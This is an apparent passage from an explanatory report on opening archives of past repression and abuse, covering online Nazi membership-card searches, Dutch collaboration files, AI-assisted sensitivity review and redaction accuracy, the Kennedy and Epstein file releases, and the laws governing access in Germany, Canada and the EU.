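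The two releases together produced at least five kinds of mistake, and each needs a different remedy.

| Mistake | Who is likely to notice | What could put it right |
|---|---|---|
| Software misreads a surname on a German card | Hardly anyone, because the family's search finds nothing | A search that tolerates misspellings |
| Software adds words that are not on the card | A reader who compares the text with the scan | An email to the newspaper |
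| A German card did not survive 1945 | Nobody who uses only the card index | Other records, such as denazification files |
| The Dutch courts' index includes a victim or witness | Relatives who know what happened | A request to the archive to remove the name |
| A reader takes a Dutch investigation for a conviction | Someone who reads the file | Publishing the outcome of the case next to the name |

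The last remedy is only a suggestion, but it would take fairly little work. A list that marked each person as convicted, not convicted or never accused would have answered the question most relatives probably had.

### People who are still alive

*Der Spiegel* leaves out party members born less than 100 years ago. In 2026 this hides people who were teenagers when the war ended. The rule is crude, since it also hides a man born in 1927 who died in 1950, but it is easy to apply because each card covers one person and gives their date of birth. It depends on the software reading that date correctly, so if the software read 1927 as 1921, *Der Spiegel* would show a card it meant to hide.

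Such a rule would not work for the Dutch files. Nearly all the suspects must be dead, since one who was 20 when the war ended would be 101 now, but a child who was five in 1945 would be 86. Charles Jeurgens, a professor of archival science at the University of Amsterdam, told the university newspaper's reporter Hell that the Data Protection Authority's biggest problem is people who appear in the files without having one of their own, such as suspects' children, victims and witnesses. He said many of them are still alive (*Amendment to the Archives Act does not make government archives immune*).

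AI makes these people much easier to find. Readers could search the paper archive only by a suspect's name, as a member of the lower house of parliament pointed out in a debate recorded in the Tweede Kamer's *Archiefwet 20* (2025). If a girl testified against her neighbour in 1946, someone could find her statement only by asking for the neighbour's file. With full-text search, anyone who types her name will find it, even if they have never heard of the neighbour.

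Hiding the identity of every living person would be a huge job. The National Archives aim to scan 152,000 pages a week until the end of 2027, for a total of about 34 million scans. Software would have to find every name in them and work out who is still alive, even when a witness statement may mention a child by first name only.

One idea under discussion is to let people report their own names after publication. This would put the burden on people in their eighties and nineties, who would first have to search the files for their names. It would not help those who prefer not to know what is in the files, and a neighbour might find a person's name before they do.

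### Sixteen visits a week

While the law remains unchanged, readers can search the scanned part of the archive on secured computers. This was first possible at the National Archives. NIOD has had two of these computers in its Amsterdam reading room since 3 February 2026, and eleven regional history centres offer the same service.

Visitors need a research interest, which can be personal, and a written decision granting access before they open a file. Academic researchers must also explain how they will handle sensitive data. Each visitor can book one three-and-a-half-hour slot a week. They may bring one other person, which might matter to someone about to find out who denounced their father. Visitors may take notes but may not take photographs or make printouts.

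NIOD's reading room has two computers and offers two slots a day, four days a week, so it can take about 16 bookings a week. *Die Zeit* and *Der Spiegel* both report millions of searches of their tools. The Dutch rules make it practically impossible to copy the archive in bulk, and a reader who has travelled to Amsterdam is more likely to open the whole file than someone who casually searches for a name online. But the rules also shut out many people with a serious interest, especially those who are too old or ill to travel.

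### The bill to put the Dutch files online

The government instead wants an online archive that everyone can search word by word, with explanations and links to other wartime sources, according to the education minister's letter *Update tijdelijke voorziening CABR en wetswijziging* (2025). The minister argued in written answers to parliament that online access would let people find out far more (Tweede Kamer, *Nota naar aanleiding van het verslag*, 2026).

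The obstacle is the Archives Act of 1995. According to Jeurgens, it lets archives process sensitive personal data to store or digitise records, but not to show them to the public. A bill to amend the act, number 36889, reached the lower house on 28 January 2026. Its text, the Tweede Kamer's *Voorstel van wet* (2026), would let archives show sensitive records to applicants whose personal interest outweighs the privacy of the people named. It would also let archives publish restricted records online. In both cases, archives would have to take suitable measures to prevent disproportionate harm to privacy.

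The bill would also require the archive to restrict open records again if sensitive or criminal data came to light in them. An AI search of old holdings might turn up a lot of such data, so the bill could close some records as well as open others.

Online publication would need the education minister's permission. Hell reports that the minister will be able to give it for archives on war, genocide and crimes against humanity. The archivists' association KVAN (2026) summarises the test for permission as a weighty public interest. The power is not limited to the collaboration files, according to an explanatory memorandum published by the Tweede Kamer, so other war archives could also go online.

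The lower house debated the bill on 10 September 2026. The same day, a motion by Heera Dijk and Van der Maas (2026) called for digital war archives that schools and teachers can use easily. The house planned to vote on 22 September. It appears to have passed the bill, because an amendment to the Archives Act was on the agenda of the Senate's education committee a week later (Eerste Kamer, 2026). The amendment was most likely bill 36889, since the Senate had already passed a separate new Archives Act by 12 May. The bill was not on the Senate's plenary agenda for 13 October, and it is unclear whether senators have voted on it since.

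Jeurgens expects difficulties even if they pass the bill. The rest of Dutch privacy law will still apply, and he says that files on suspects who are still alive will never go online. The bill would give the archive a legal basis for publishing, but the archive would still have to decide how to handle the living witnesses and children in other people's files.

### Explaining a card

*Die Zeit* published historical articles along with its search tool, partly to explain what readers can learn from the date a member joined. Only a fairly small share of members joined before Hitler took power in 1933. So many people applied afterwards that the party stopped admitting new members, and there was a second rush when it reopened membership in 1937. *Der Spiegel* shows similar information with each result. It explains, for instance, that the party's earliest supporters counted as "old fighters", while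 others sometimes regarded later applicants as opportunists.

This is much better than a bare card, but readers may infer a person's motive from the date they joined the Nazi Party. DW's *How do Germans cope with having Nazi grandparents?* (2026) reports that Christian Staas, who heads the history department at *Die Zeit*, thinks anyone who joined before 1933 must have believed in the ideology. That is a reasonable inference about early members, but it is much less clear why any one person joined in 1937. A descendant of two members told DW that one might have given in to peer pressure and the other, a cattle dealer, might have joined for business reasons, but that the family could now only speculate.

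The explanations also cost money. The *Die Zeit* tool is open only to subscribers, with an introductory offer of €1 for four weeks, according to Who Do You Think You Are? Magazine's *I feel betrayed by my father*. The American scans are free, but they are hard to search and come without the newspaper's articles. Someone who doesn't pay therefore gets the records without the context, which a public archive would presumably avoid.

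The historian Johannes Spohr told Arens that looking at a card is the start of research and that membership alone reveals relatively little. He and the historian Götz Aly think the data could be most useful for local studies, for example of who joined in a particular town and when. But Loos says the database is not yet consistent enough for much large-scale analysis and works far better for finding people by name.

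### What families found

DW cites a study in which more than two-thirds of Germans believed that their ancestors were not Nazis, and over 30% thought that their ancestors had helped the victims. In 1945, one in five adult Germans belonged to the party. If each of a person's four grandparents independently had a 20% chance of being a member, only about 41% of people (0.8⁴) would have no member among them. Membership ran in families, so the true figure was probably higher, and many people would not call a grandfather who merely paid his dues a Nazi. Still, the gap between this estimate and what people believed is large enough that many searches must have surprised the people who made them.

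Margrit Braig-Kienzle, 77, found her father among the members. The family had always described him as "politically unreliable" under the Nazis, and he had sounded like a victim when he talked about that time. She told an interviewer that she felt betrayed and no longer knew what to believe. Her children have been looking for explanations of why he joined. Annette, 62, was surprised that the only members she found were her father and one of his brothers, because she had expected more. She does not plan to tell her mother, who thinks the subject is best left alone.

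Others were relieved to have something definite. Hanno Dannenfeldt, who had thought of his grandfather as a left-wing trade unionist, told DW he was frustrated that the names had come out so late. Earlier family conversations had been superficial because nobody had anything in writing. *Die Zeit* had expected complaints, but Aisch told GIJN that many readers wrote to thank the newspaper. This is the newspaper's account of how its own product was received, and readers who were badly upset may not have written in.

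Aly expects some family legends to prove false but no serious quarrels after more than 80 years. This sounds right for great-grandchildren, who often never met the person on the card. But Braig-Kienzle is a daughter, and people her age are learning about someone who brought them up.

Hollmann writes that the public response exceeded all expectations and that it is too early to say how it will change the way Germans deal with their history. He sees the response as a reason to publish more, and does not complain about losing control of the cards. The Federal Archives already have over 80 million scans online and plan to add the essential records of the Nazi period up to the start of the war by 2028. Hollmann regards them as a protective wall against denial.

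The tools have also increased his staff's workload. Hollmann reports a jump in requests since April 2026, as people who had found a card wanted to know more. But the archive's spokesman told Arens that requests about people in the Nazi period, usually 75,000 or more a year, began rising in December 2025. That was before the American release, so the search tools can't explain all of the increase. Arens also mentions a longer-term rise in interest, partly because many baby boomers are retiring and have time for family history.

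### Harm, and the people who are not on the cards

GIJN, KNA and DW mention no attacks or lawsuits over the German search tools, and no study of whether the tools have changed people's trust in their relatives, the press or the state. The lack of reported violence is unsurprising because nearly everyone on the cards is dead, and it doesn't show that files naming living informers could be released safely.

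The losses of 1945 would make it possible to study trust. Germans had to state on their denazification questionnaires whether they had been party members, so researchers could use those files to identify members whether or not their cards survived. They could then compare the descendants of members whose cards are online with those of members whose cards are gone. The families had no say in which cards survived, but some parts of the index may have lost more cards than others, so researchers would have to compare people from the same regions.

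The clearest complaint of misuse concerns people born after the war. Aly says that highly respected media have been looking for Nazi ancestors of prominent politicians in the far-right AfD party, and that journalists have tried three times to get him to help. He refused. In KNA's *Historiker Aly* (2026), he warns against using the cards for denunciation and says that politicians, including those in the AfD, are not responsible for their forebears. A rule that hides members born less than 100 years ago does not protect a living politician whose grandfather's card is online.

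## Automated declassification and redaction

A rule about birth dates, like *Der Spiegel*'s, isn't enough to determine what to redact on a page that mentions several people for different reasons. Someone has to decide line by line. In this process, called sensitivity review, people check records before release for material that could harm individuals or the state. Governments now use software for part of it, but mostly on diplomatic cables and emails, so the evidence on how well the software works comes from records unlike the Stasi's.

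### How software decides what to withhold

The simplest method is to search for patterns and names. A US Social Security number has nine digits in a fixed layout, so a short rule can find nearly all of them in clean text. The Freedom of the Press Foundation counts them among the easiest things to redact automatically. Software can also search for names from a list of victims, but this search misses nicknames, people not on the list and any name that the transcription software misread.

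Officials train a classifier on thousands of documents that reviewers have already released or withheld. It learns which features go with each decision, then scores new documents. In the US State Department's system, a score near 0 means that a cable can probably be released and a score near 1 means that it should probably stay secret, according to slides on the website of the National Academies (2024). *The FACTS of Technology-Assisted Sensitivity Review* (2019) describes a version in which a person reviews documents in batches and the classifier learns from each batch to help it assess the next. A classifier also learns the reviewers' habits, so if they withheld too much, it probably will too.

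A language model can follow written instructions, so it doesn't need thousands of examples. Larooij and Graus (2026), in *To Redact, or not to Redact?*, tested this on sentences from Clinton White House papers. US law lets agencies withhold internal advice given before a decision. One set of instructions required the model to check first whether the decision was still open, then whether the sentence expressed an opinion or a recommendation, before answering. In principle, a model could also use the rest of the page, for example to recognize that "the headmaster" identifies someone because another paragraph names the school. The experiment didn't test this, because it presented each sentence on its own.

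Archives can combine these methods. In *Sifting the Digital Heap* (2026), John Sheridan of the UK National Archives describes a "series of sieves" in which simple tools are used first, then more sophisticated models, and experts handle whatever is left. People may also check a sample of what the software has cleared.

### Precision and recall

Recall is the share of sensitive pages that the software flags. Precision is the share of flagged pages that are sensitive. If an archive has 1 million pages, of which 50,000 are sensitive, software with 98% recall flags 49,000 of them. The archive releases the other 1,000 by mistake, which could hurt a lot of people. At 50% precision, the software flags 98,000 pages in total, so people have to check less than a tenth of the archive.

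The software has cleared 902,000 pages, and about one in 900 of them is sensitive. Checking a sample would not catch many of these mistakes. Someone who read 1,000 of the cleared pages at random would have about a one in three chance of finding none.

An archive can raise recall by lowering the score at which the software flags a page, but this usually reduces precision and gives people more to read. Researchers generally give recall more weight, because checking a harmless page takes only a few minutes, while nobody can take back a sensitive page once it is public.

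### What the tests have found

Measured recall is well below 98%. Larooij and Graus compared Qwen3.5 9B, a small model that an agency can run on its own computer, with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which runs on Google's servers. In *A Sensitivity-Aware Test Collection for Search Among Personal Information*, McKechnie, McDonald and Macdonald (2026) looked for personal matters in emails from Enron, an energy company that collapsed after an accounting fraud. BERT and T5 are older language models that researchers train for a single task.

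| Records | Software | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House sentences | BERT, trained on similar sentences | 71% | 73% |
| White House sentences | Qwen3.5 9B, with examples and step-by-step instructions | 80% | 54% |
| White House sentences | Gemini 2.5 Flash, with a simple question | 81% | 55% |
| Enron emails labelled by people | T5, trained on similar emails | 53% | 47% |

Qwen and Gemini performed about equally well, which is useful because many governments can't send unreviewed records to an outside company but could run Qwen on their own computers. Both are small or inexpensive models, and the strongest models of late 2026 may well do better.

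McKechnie and colleagues also report a better result for T5 on a larger collection of emails, with 76% recall and 60% precision. But they had used a T5 model to label most of those emails, so the result seems mainly to measure how well one model agrees with another.

Precision also depends on how common sensitive material is. About 29% of the White House sentences were sensitive, compared with 5% of the pages in the example above. If Qwen flagged harmless pages as often as it flagged harmless sentences, it would flag nearly 300,000 of the million pages, and about 13% of those would be sensitive. It would still miss 10,000 sensitive pages.

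Even mediocre software can help human reviewers, though. McDonald, Macdonald and Ounis (2020), in *How the Accuracy and Confidence of Sensitivity Classification Affects Digital Sensitivity Review*, gave eight people real UK government documents to review. In some batches the reviewers saw predictions that caught three of the five sensitive documents and wrongly flagged three of the 15 others. These predictions raised their accuracy by 38% and their reading speed by 72%. Perfect predictions raised accuracy by 60%. Because the accuracy measure has a maximum of 1, the reviewers must have scored no more than about 0.63 without help, and tossing a coin would score 0.5. They had a background in politics or international relations but only brief training in the task. Experienced officials would presumably do better, but unaided human review is still less accurate than people tend to assume.

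Wrong predictions can mislead even specialists. *Assessing the Impact of Automated Document Classification Decisions on Human Decision-Making* (Stites, Howell and Baxley, 2023) reports two tests at Sandia National Laboratories, which works on nuclear weapons. In the first, 14 trained reviewers looked for classified paragraphs. When a machine-learning model wrongly labelled a paragraph unclassified and showed the terms behind its decision, the reviewers' success rate fell by 25%. A wrong label without an explanation had no clear effect. Wrong suggestions also had no clear effect in the second test, which used full-length documents, but only seven people took part. A human check is therefore less independent if the reviewer sees the machine's answer first.

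### Government trials

The State Department has one of the best-documented automated declassification systems in regular use. According to the American Historical Association, the department began with cables because they have a consistent format and it had years of past decisions to use for training. It was reviewing over 100,000 cables a year and expected to have to review more than 650,000 a year by 2030. By June 2024 the software had reviewed 450,000 cables and cut the number that people had to read by 80%, according to the State Department's *AI Pilot Results* (2024). People still check quality and read the cables that the model classifies with low confidence.

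An official told Federal News Network that the model was 97% as accurate as humans, and that some of the remaining 3% came from faulty data. A model with high accuracy can still have poor recall. If reviewers withheld only three cables in 100, a program that released everything would agree with them 97% of the time but miss every cable they withheld. Without separate figures for the cables that reviewers wanted to withhold, people outside the department can't judge how safe the system is.

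*History Lab AI*, a set of slides from Columbia University's History Lab, reports 93% accuracy in predicting classification. This figure has the same problem, because the model has learned what officials did rather than what they should have done. The lab, which has put more than 5 million declassified documents into one database, is also trying to find documents that officials kept secret unnecessarily. A document marked secret is worth reviewing if it closely resembles thousands that officials left unclassified, but the model can't determine whether the marking was justified.

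British figures are mostly about speed. *AI for accountability*, an article from the public research funder UKRI, reports that the Cabinet Office's AI can go through more than 11 million records in one cycle, compared with about 200,000 a year for a person. It credits the system with avoiding £2.2 million in costs but gives no accuracy figure. The Cabinet Office's *Automated Digital Document Review* also presents the tool as a way to separate records worth keeping from those to destroy, which is a different task from finding a sensitive paragraph. The Foreign Office's records service has used AI to help its sensitivity reviewers since 2019, according to FCDO Services' *Using AI to process digital records*. Most departments are less prepared. Their records teams reported a lack of digital skills and no influence over the funding they would need, according to The National Archives' *Digital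 ASSR Maturity Assessment Tool Introduction Document* (2025).

### The Kennedy files

In March 2025 the US National Archives (2025) took less than 24 hours to release over 80,000 pages on the assassination of President John F. Kennedy. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), then led by Tulsi Gabbard, had promised in *Previously-Classified President John F. Kennedy Assassination Collection Records Now Released* that the pages would come out "with no redactions".

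The files exposed Social Security numbers and other private details of more than 400 former congressional staff members and other people. In *Statement of John Davisson*, testimony to Congress for the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), Davisson (2025) points out that the National Archives had previously redacted much of this material and that the new release removed the redactions. Some of the numbers belonged to people who had applied in the 1990s for security clearances to review Kennedy records, according to an AP story in Tallahatchie News. The White House promised credit monitoring and new numbers.

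Gabbard told a technology conference that June that AI had scanned the files on John and Robert Kennedy for anything that should stay classified, much faster than people could have, according to AP's *Gabbard says AI is speeding up intel work including release of* (2025). In *The Independent*'s *Tulsi Gabbard says she used AI to decide which JFK assassination files*, Baio quotes her as saying that the tool could also look for material "sensitive for living family members", but notes that the tool's part in the March release is unclear.

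Archivists had already found many of the Social Security numbers, but the decision to publish without redactions overrode their work. Even a perfect detector would have helped only if someone had been willing to act on its results, so the release doesn't prove that AI can't find these numbers.

Historians gained from the release, but those gains did not require disclosing anyone's Social Security number. ABC News' *A dump of JFK-related records reveals past CIA secrets* reports that a newly uncovered passage in a memo to Kennedy said the CIA controlled 47% of the political officers in US embassies.

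### The Epstein files

The files on the financier and convicted sex offender Jeffrey Epstein are recent criminal case records, not an archive of past repression, but they offer a test of hurried mass redaction. A law signed on 19 November 2025 gave the US Justice Department little time to remove victims' identities and publish nearly everything it held in searchable, downloadable form.

Within days of the first large release in December, readers found that they could reveal blacked-out passages in one court document by copying them into another program, as The Washington Times (2025) reported. This can happen when someone draws a black box over text without deleting it. The document came from a civil case against the executors of Epstein's estate. The department later said that it had published outside documents with whatever redactions they already had, so it may not have made the faulty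 redactions itself.

The largest release followed on 30 January 2026 and brought the total to nearly 3.5 million pages. The Justice Department's letter to Congress, *Epstein Files Transparency Act* (2026), describes the review process. More than 500 reviewers did the first check, and 40 specialised lawyers then examined a sample of their work. Lawyers in New York also searched some of the files for known victims' names. The department had collected over 6 million pages. If 500 people had shared these equally, each would have read about 170 pages every day for 72 days.

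The letter admitted that inconsistencies were likely. Within days the department withdrew several thousand items after lawyers said the release had upended the lives of nearly 100 victims, according to The Standard's *Government says its fixing redactions in Epstein related files*. The exposed material included nude photographs with visible faces. NPR's *Powerful people, random redactions* (2026) reports that some of the exposed names had never been public. The department told judges that victims and their lawyers had also found nicknames, email addresses and family names that could identify the victims, according to Michigan Public (2026). A search for known names would miss all of these.

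Six months later, journalists at DW still found dozens of files that could identify survivors, witnesses or informants. In one transcript, a survivor's name was redacted everywhere except on the last page, where a lawyer thanked her by name. DW's *Epstein files* (2026) also describes two copies of a recorded call to a tip line, one with the caller's phone number bleeped out and the other with the full name and number audible. Survivors have reported harassment and physical threats.

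Taking files down did not solve the problem, because a volunteer preservation project had copied the early release and the copies remained available. By comparing digital fingerprints of the files, DW found that more than 500,000 had disappeared from the official site within about two weeks. Anyone who has both versions can also see what the department changed, so redacting a name after release can draw attention to it.

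The department's letter describes manual review and keyword searches and does not mention AI, so the department's failures are evidence about rushed human redaction. Software that compared every copy of a recording, or every mention of a name, might have prevented some of the failures.

### How readers can work out a missing name

Blacking out a name does not always hide the person. Suppose an archivist blacks out the subject's name in a report from a town of 20,000 adults. The text still shows that the subject was a teacher (one adult in 100), about 40 years old (one in 20) and recently back from abroad (one in 50). If these facts are unrelated, the expected number of people in the town who fit all three by chance is only 0.2. A teacher who fits is therefore very probably the subject, and neighbours may be able to identify that person without a computer.

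Redaction is also less reliable for people who are mentioned repeatedly. If a file mentions a woman 20 times and reviewers catch each mention with 98% probability, the chance that they miss at least one is about one in three (1 − 0.98²⁰), assuming the misses are independent. A single missed mention can reveal that the redacted ones refer to her. Recall of 98% for pages or mentions can therefore mean much weaker protection for a person.

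Secret police files are also difficult to redact because readers may have been present at the events described. If an informer reported on a dinner for four, the other three guests can probably guess who it was even if the archive has redacted the name. Redacting the description of the dinner as well would protect the informer but remove what the victim wanted to know.

Record linkage may let strangers make such guesses too, as in the proposal to identify the Americans behind Soviet cover names. Before a release, an archive could ask someone outside the review team to try to identify a sample of the people whose names it has removed. This would test whether redaction hides people's identities, whereas recall only measures how many of the marked words or pages the reviewers caught.

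### Too much released and too much hidden

Davisson complains that agencies release too much personal information when they hurry. EPIC has campaigned for open government for decades, but he argues that private details rarely help the public understand what officials did. Joseph diGenova, a former campaign lawyer for President Trump, blamed incompetent reviewers and planned to sue after the Kennedy release exposed his data.

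Officials are also accused of hiding too much. CNN's *Justice Department under scrutiny for revealing victim info and concealing possible enablers*, by Herb, Lee and Robertson, found that the department had redacted the names of alleged co-conspirators in a draft indictment of Epstein. CBS News' *What's missing from the Epstein files?* identified missing documents and gaps in the emails. The department withheld or redacted about 200,000 pages, citing legal privilege, and says that many of the other unpublished pages were duplicates or irrelevant. It told Congress that its redactions followed the law, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Tells Lawmakers Epstein File Redactions Complied With Law* (2026).

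For older records, much of the delay comes from sending the same document to several agencies, which the Freedom of the Press Foundation calls wasteful. Faster reading by AI does not shorten the queue at the next agency. In June 2026 the State Department addressed the delay more directly by telling other agencies that they no longer had to consult it before releasing certain information from 2006 or earlier (Powers, 2026, *Updated Department of State Declassification Referral Waiver*).

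Some people complain that the same release redacted both too much and too little. A survivor told Congress that redactions in the Epstein records still protected the rich and powerful while "my name was exposed to the world". In November 2026 the Republican-led House Oversight Committee also faulted the administration for botching the process, according to AP's *House Oversight Committee criticizes Trump administration over release of Epstein records* (2026).

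Flagging more pages would reduce missed redactions but increase unnecessary ones, whereas more time or more accurate review could reduce both. Any reader can come across a name that should have been covered, but only someone with access to the original can tell whether a black bar protects a victim or an accomplice. The Justice Department offered to let members of Congress read the unredacted pages, and its inspector general began auditing the release in April 2026.

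## Laws and rules on access to records of past abuse

Congress wrote the Epstein law for a single set of files. Germany's Stasi Records Act, in force since 1991, also covers only one secret police force's files, but it gives informers different rights from the people they spied on. Elsewhere, access depends on a mix of UN principles, professional codes, court rulings and data protection law, much of which does not bind the people who now hold copies.

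### Germany's Stasi Records Act

Nobody may use the Stasi's files unless the Act allows it, and the Federal Archives decide on each request. A person's access depends on their relationship with the Stasi. The Act distinguishes people the Stasi deliberately spied on, its officers and informers, people it favoured, and third parties, whom the files mention for other reasons. Archivists must classify a person separately for each piece of information. Christa Wolf, for example, would count as an informer in the reports she gave the Stasi around 1960 and as someone it spied on in the later files about her.

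The table gives the main rights, based on an English translation of the law, BStU's *Stasi Records Act* (2017).

| Who asks | What they may see | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Someone the Stasi spied on | Their own records, free of charge and without giving a reason | Archivists black out details about other victims and third parties |
| A third party | The information about them | They must help to locate it, and the search must be worth the effort |
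| A close relative of someone dead or missing | Records that help to clear the person's name or establish their fate, or that serve another legitimate interest | No access if the dead person would clearly have objected |
| A former officer or informer | Their own personnel record | They may see reports they wrote only for a good reason, and not if victims' interests weigh more |
| A researcher or journalist | Records on officers, informers, public figures in their public role, and people who died at least 30 years ago | The archive must weigh the interests of the people named |

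Files often identify informers only by a code name. Someone who has read her own file can ask for an informer's real name, and the archive must give it to her if its records identify the person with certainty. The same applies to anyone who denounced her in writing, if the report could have been used against her. The archive cannot refuse because an informer wants to stay anonymous. The Act makes an exception only for people who were under 18 when they informed.

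Relatives have weaker rights. They can't use the files to settle a property dispute or a family quarrel, or to trace their family origins, according to the archive's guidance for BStU applicants.

Redaction depends on what a passage is about as well as whom it names. Bundesarchiv's *Why are Stasi files redacted?* gives an invented example in which a Stasi report contains praise for a public prosecutor's work and adds that he is married, has two children and enjoys sailing. The archive may publish the part about his work, but it must redact the rest, because in those details he counts as a private person whom the Stasi watched. A program that only searched for his name could not make this distinction.

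People who object to a file's contents can have the archive attach their objection on a separate sheet, leaving the original unchanged. Before researchers or journalists see records about public figures or officials, the archive must normally notify the people concerned and consider their objections. If they still disagree, the archive must wait two weeks after telling them its decision before giving access.

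An older translation of the Act, BStU's *Stasi Files Act* (1991), includes a section that would have let people the Stasi had spied on apply from January 1999 to have their details made anonymous, with exceptions for research and for evidence that others needed. Parliament changed the section less than two weeks before that date and repealed it in 2002, which preserved historians' sources but ended the prospect of anonymity for ordinary victims. The bill that repealed it, the Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Fünften Gesetzes zur Änderung des Stasi-Unterlagen-Gesetzes*, also introduced advance notice for public figures.

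The Act also restricts the archive's use of software. The current German text, Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Stasi-Unterlagen-Gesetz* (1991), allows computer processing of personal information only as far as the archive's tasks require. The archive may not set up a system that lets outsiders retrieve this information automatically. It may publish records online to explain how the Stasi worked, but the limits on publishing names still apply. It may use a contractor only if doing the work itself would be impossible or take disproportionate effort, and the contractor must follow its instructions. The archive therefore almost certainly could not offer a search tool like *Die Zeit*'s for the Stasi files.

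AI could still widen access by helping archivists process records faster. People have a right to know what the archive holds about them, but only in records that archivists have already processed, so faster processing would extend that right to more pages.

### What the UN and archivists recommend

The closest international equivalent is a set of UN principles against impunity. *Updated Set of principles for the protection and promotion of human rights* (Orentlicher, 2005) presents them as guidelines for governments, so a victim can't sue a ministry for ignoring them.

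The principles call on states to preserve archives of abuse and to penalise anyone who destroys or hides them. Victims and their relatives should have access so that they can claim their rights, and accused people so that they can defend themselves. Historians should also have access, subject to reasonable limits that protect victims' privacy and safety. Everyone should be able to find out whether a state archive names them. If they dispute a record, the archive should provide their reply whenever someone requests the record. This covers people identified only indirectly, such as a teacher whose name is blacked out but whom neighbours can still recognise.

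Truth commissions face a stricter rule. Before naming a perpetrator, a commission must try to corroborate the accusation and let the accused person answer. Orentlicher includes no similar duty for archives that publish old files in bulk, even though secret police officers may have invented accusations in those files.

A report to the UN Human Rights Council recommends telling witnesses that their testimony may later become accessible under certain conditions. A witness who agreed to this in the 1990s probably imagined a historian in a reading room rather than a stranger searching for her name online. An archive that adds full-text search may therefore go beyond what its witnesses accepted, even if the written conditions have not changed.

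A draft of the International Council on Archives' *Basic Principles on the Role of Archivists and Records Managers* (2016) says archivists should prevent the destruction of likely evidence of human rights violations and give priority to describing such records. It also calls for public notice before anyone disposes of a truth commission's papers. The commentary warns that opening archives uncritically may violate people's privacy and expose them to retaliation.

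The International Council on Archives says it endorsed the principles later that year as a working document for discussion and use. An archivist can cite them when a minister orders records to be hastily released or quietly destroyed, but they do not give her the power to refuse.

### Consent and destruction in Canada

Canada's Supreme Court approved the destruction of records that describe severe abuse. For more than a century, until the 1990s, over 150,000 Indigenous children (First Nations, Inuit and Métis) had to attend residential schools, which religious organisations ran and the government funded. Thousands suffered physical, emotional or sexual abuse there. A 2006 settlement paid former students according to how long they attended, and set up a separate process for claims of serious abuse.

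To claim compensation, residential school survivors had to describe the abuse in detail to an adjudicator. The files also included their medical, psychiatric, financial and prison histories, according to *SCC rules residential school survivors' testimony should be kept private* (Robinson, 2017). The government kept copies of the files, and the chief adjudicator and Canada's truth commission both asked an Ontario court what should happen to them.

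In 2014 Justice Perell ordered that each survivor's records be destroyed after 15 years unless the survivor chose to preserve them. "It is the survivor's story to tell or not tell," he wrote, as quoted by LawNow. He also required a programme to inform survivors of the choice. Preserved records would go to a national research centre, with other people's personal details removed.

The federal government argued that these were government records, so its laws on archives, privacy and access to information applied and the judge had no power to destroy them. The Supreme Court of Canada unanimously rejected this argument in *Canada (P.G.) c. Fontaine* (2017). According to the headnote, the judge could decide what happened to the files whether or not they were government records, because the courts supervised the settlement. Claimants and alleged perpetrators had both relied on promises of confidentiality,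 and the process could not have worked without them.

The main objection is that Canada will lose much of its most detailed evidence of what happened in the schools. Justice Sharpe of the Ontario Court of Appeal thought that federal archive law should apply. According to Law Times, he quoted the truth commission's argument that "reconciliation requires knowledge, not destruction". The default makes the loss larger, because the records of survivors who never hear about the choice, or die before making it, will also disappear. However, *In Defence of Canada (Attorney General) v. Fontaine*, a law review comment, argues that critics have badly misrepresented the decision.

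The court's point about confidentiality is hard to rebut. Many of these accounts might not exist if survivors had expected the state to keep them, and breaking the promise of confidentiality would give victims elsewhere a reason not to testify. Sealing the files for a century would have preserved the records, but survivors would have had to trust every future government to keep them sealed.

The Canadian ruling interprets one settlement, so it does not give everyone in an archive of abuse a right to have their records destroyed. It would be hard to extend to secret police files, because the people in them never agreed to give evidence and nobody promised them anything. They arguably have a stronger moral claim to erasure than the Canadian survivors, who chose to speak, but German law gives people in Stasi files no such right. One reason is that a file often concerns several people, and a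 page that humiliates one of them may be evidence that another needs to prove their case.

### When a community decides

Individual consent does not determine what a community may do with records about its members. First Nations in Canada developed the OCAP principles (ownership, control, access and possession) in the late 1990s to deal with this. Possession matters because a community that physically holds the data does not have to rely on a ministry's promises about it. The CARE principles (collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics), which the Global Indigenous Data Alliance published in 2019, apply similar ideas to Indigenous peoples worldwide.

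Under these principles, a First Nation might let families see a school's burial records before anyone else, or refuse to let a company train AI on its elders' recorded testimony. Caswell notes that some archival scholars also support giving priority to community members or survivors. This departs from the usual library rule of equal access for everyone.

Deciding who speaks for the group is difficult. A council may want to preserve testimony that a survivor wants destroyed, or may include relatives of someone the testimony accuses. OCAP and CARE do not by themselves provide a court where the survivor could object. The principles also work best for peoples with their own institutions. The millions of East Germans whom the Stasi watched have victims' associations, but no body with the authority to decide for all of them.

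### European data protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects only living people. Countries can also protect the dead, and Germany does so for the Stasi files. Researchers can generally publish personal details from these files 30 years after the person's death. If the archive can't find out when someone died without unreasonable effort, the limit is 110 years after birth. A baby born in 1989 and mentioned in the files could therefore remain protected until 2099.

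The GDPR strictly limits the processing of information about living people's health, religion, political opinions and sex lives, all of which interested secret police forces. An archive can process such information if a law allows archiving in the public interest and provides safeguards. It can process information about criminal convictions and offences only under official control or with specific legal authority. According to the GDPR's preamble, countries may allow archives to process information on political behaviour under former totalitarian regimes, but each country must write its own rules, as the Dutch parliament has tried to do for the collaboration files.

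The GDPR normally lets people correct information about themselves, object to its use or have it erased. Archives get exceptions because historical records would be of little use if everyone named in them could change them. According to the legal text from the Bundesministerium der Justiz, people can see and correct their information in the Stasi archive, or object to its use, only as far as the Stasi Records Act allows. Someone who finds a false statement about themselves can therefore add a note but can't have the statement removed.

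If a dead man's file mentions that his daughter received psychiatric treatment, that information stays protected while she is alive. The same applies to information about the living witnesses and children in the Dutch files.

### New rules on AI

The EU's AI Act does not regulate who may search an archive or which names it should remove, and it does not list archives among the high-risk uses subject to its strictest requirements. A few of its general rules could still apply. An archive's chatbot would have to make clear that it is a machine. Software for selecting job applicants counts as high-risk, so the strictest requirements could apply if an employer used it to check applicants against opened files. The Act also bans building facial recognition databases by indiscriminately scraping photographs from the internet, which would include prisoners' photographs on an archive's website.

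Recent guidance for archivists is mostly about how to use AI. The Archives and Records Association's *AI preparedness guidelines for archivists*, published in February 2026, explain how to prepare collections for AI. The US National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*, issued in August 2026, covers which AI materials count as federal records and expressly sets no policy on privacy or ethical use.

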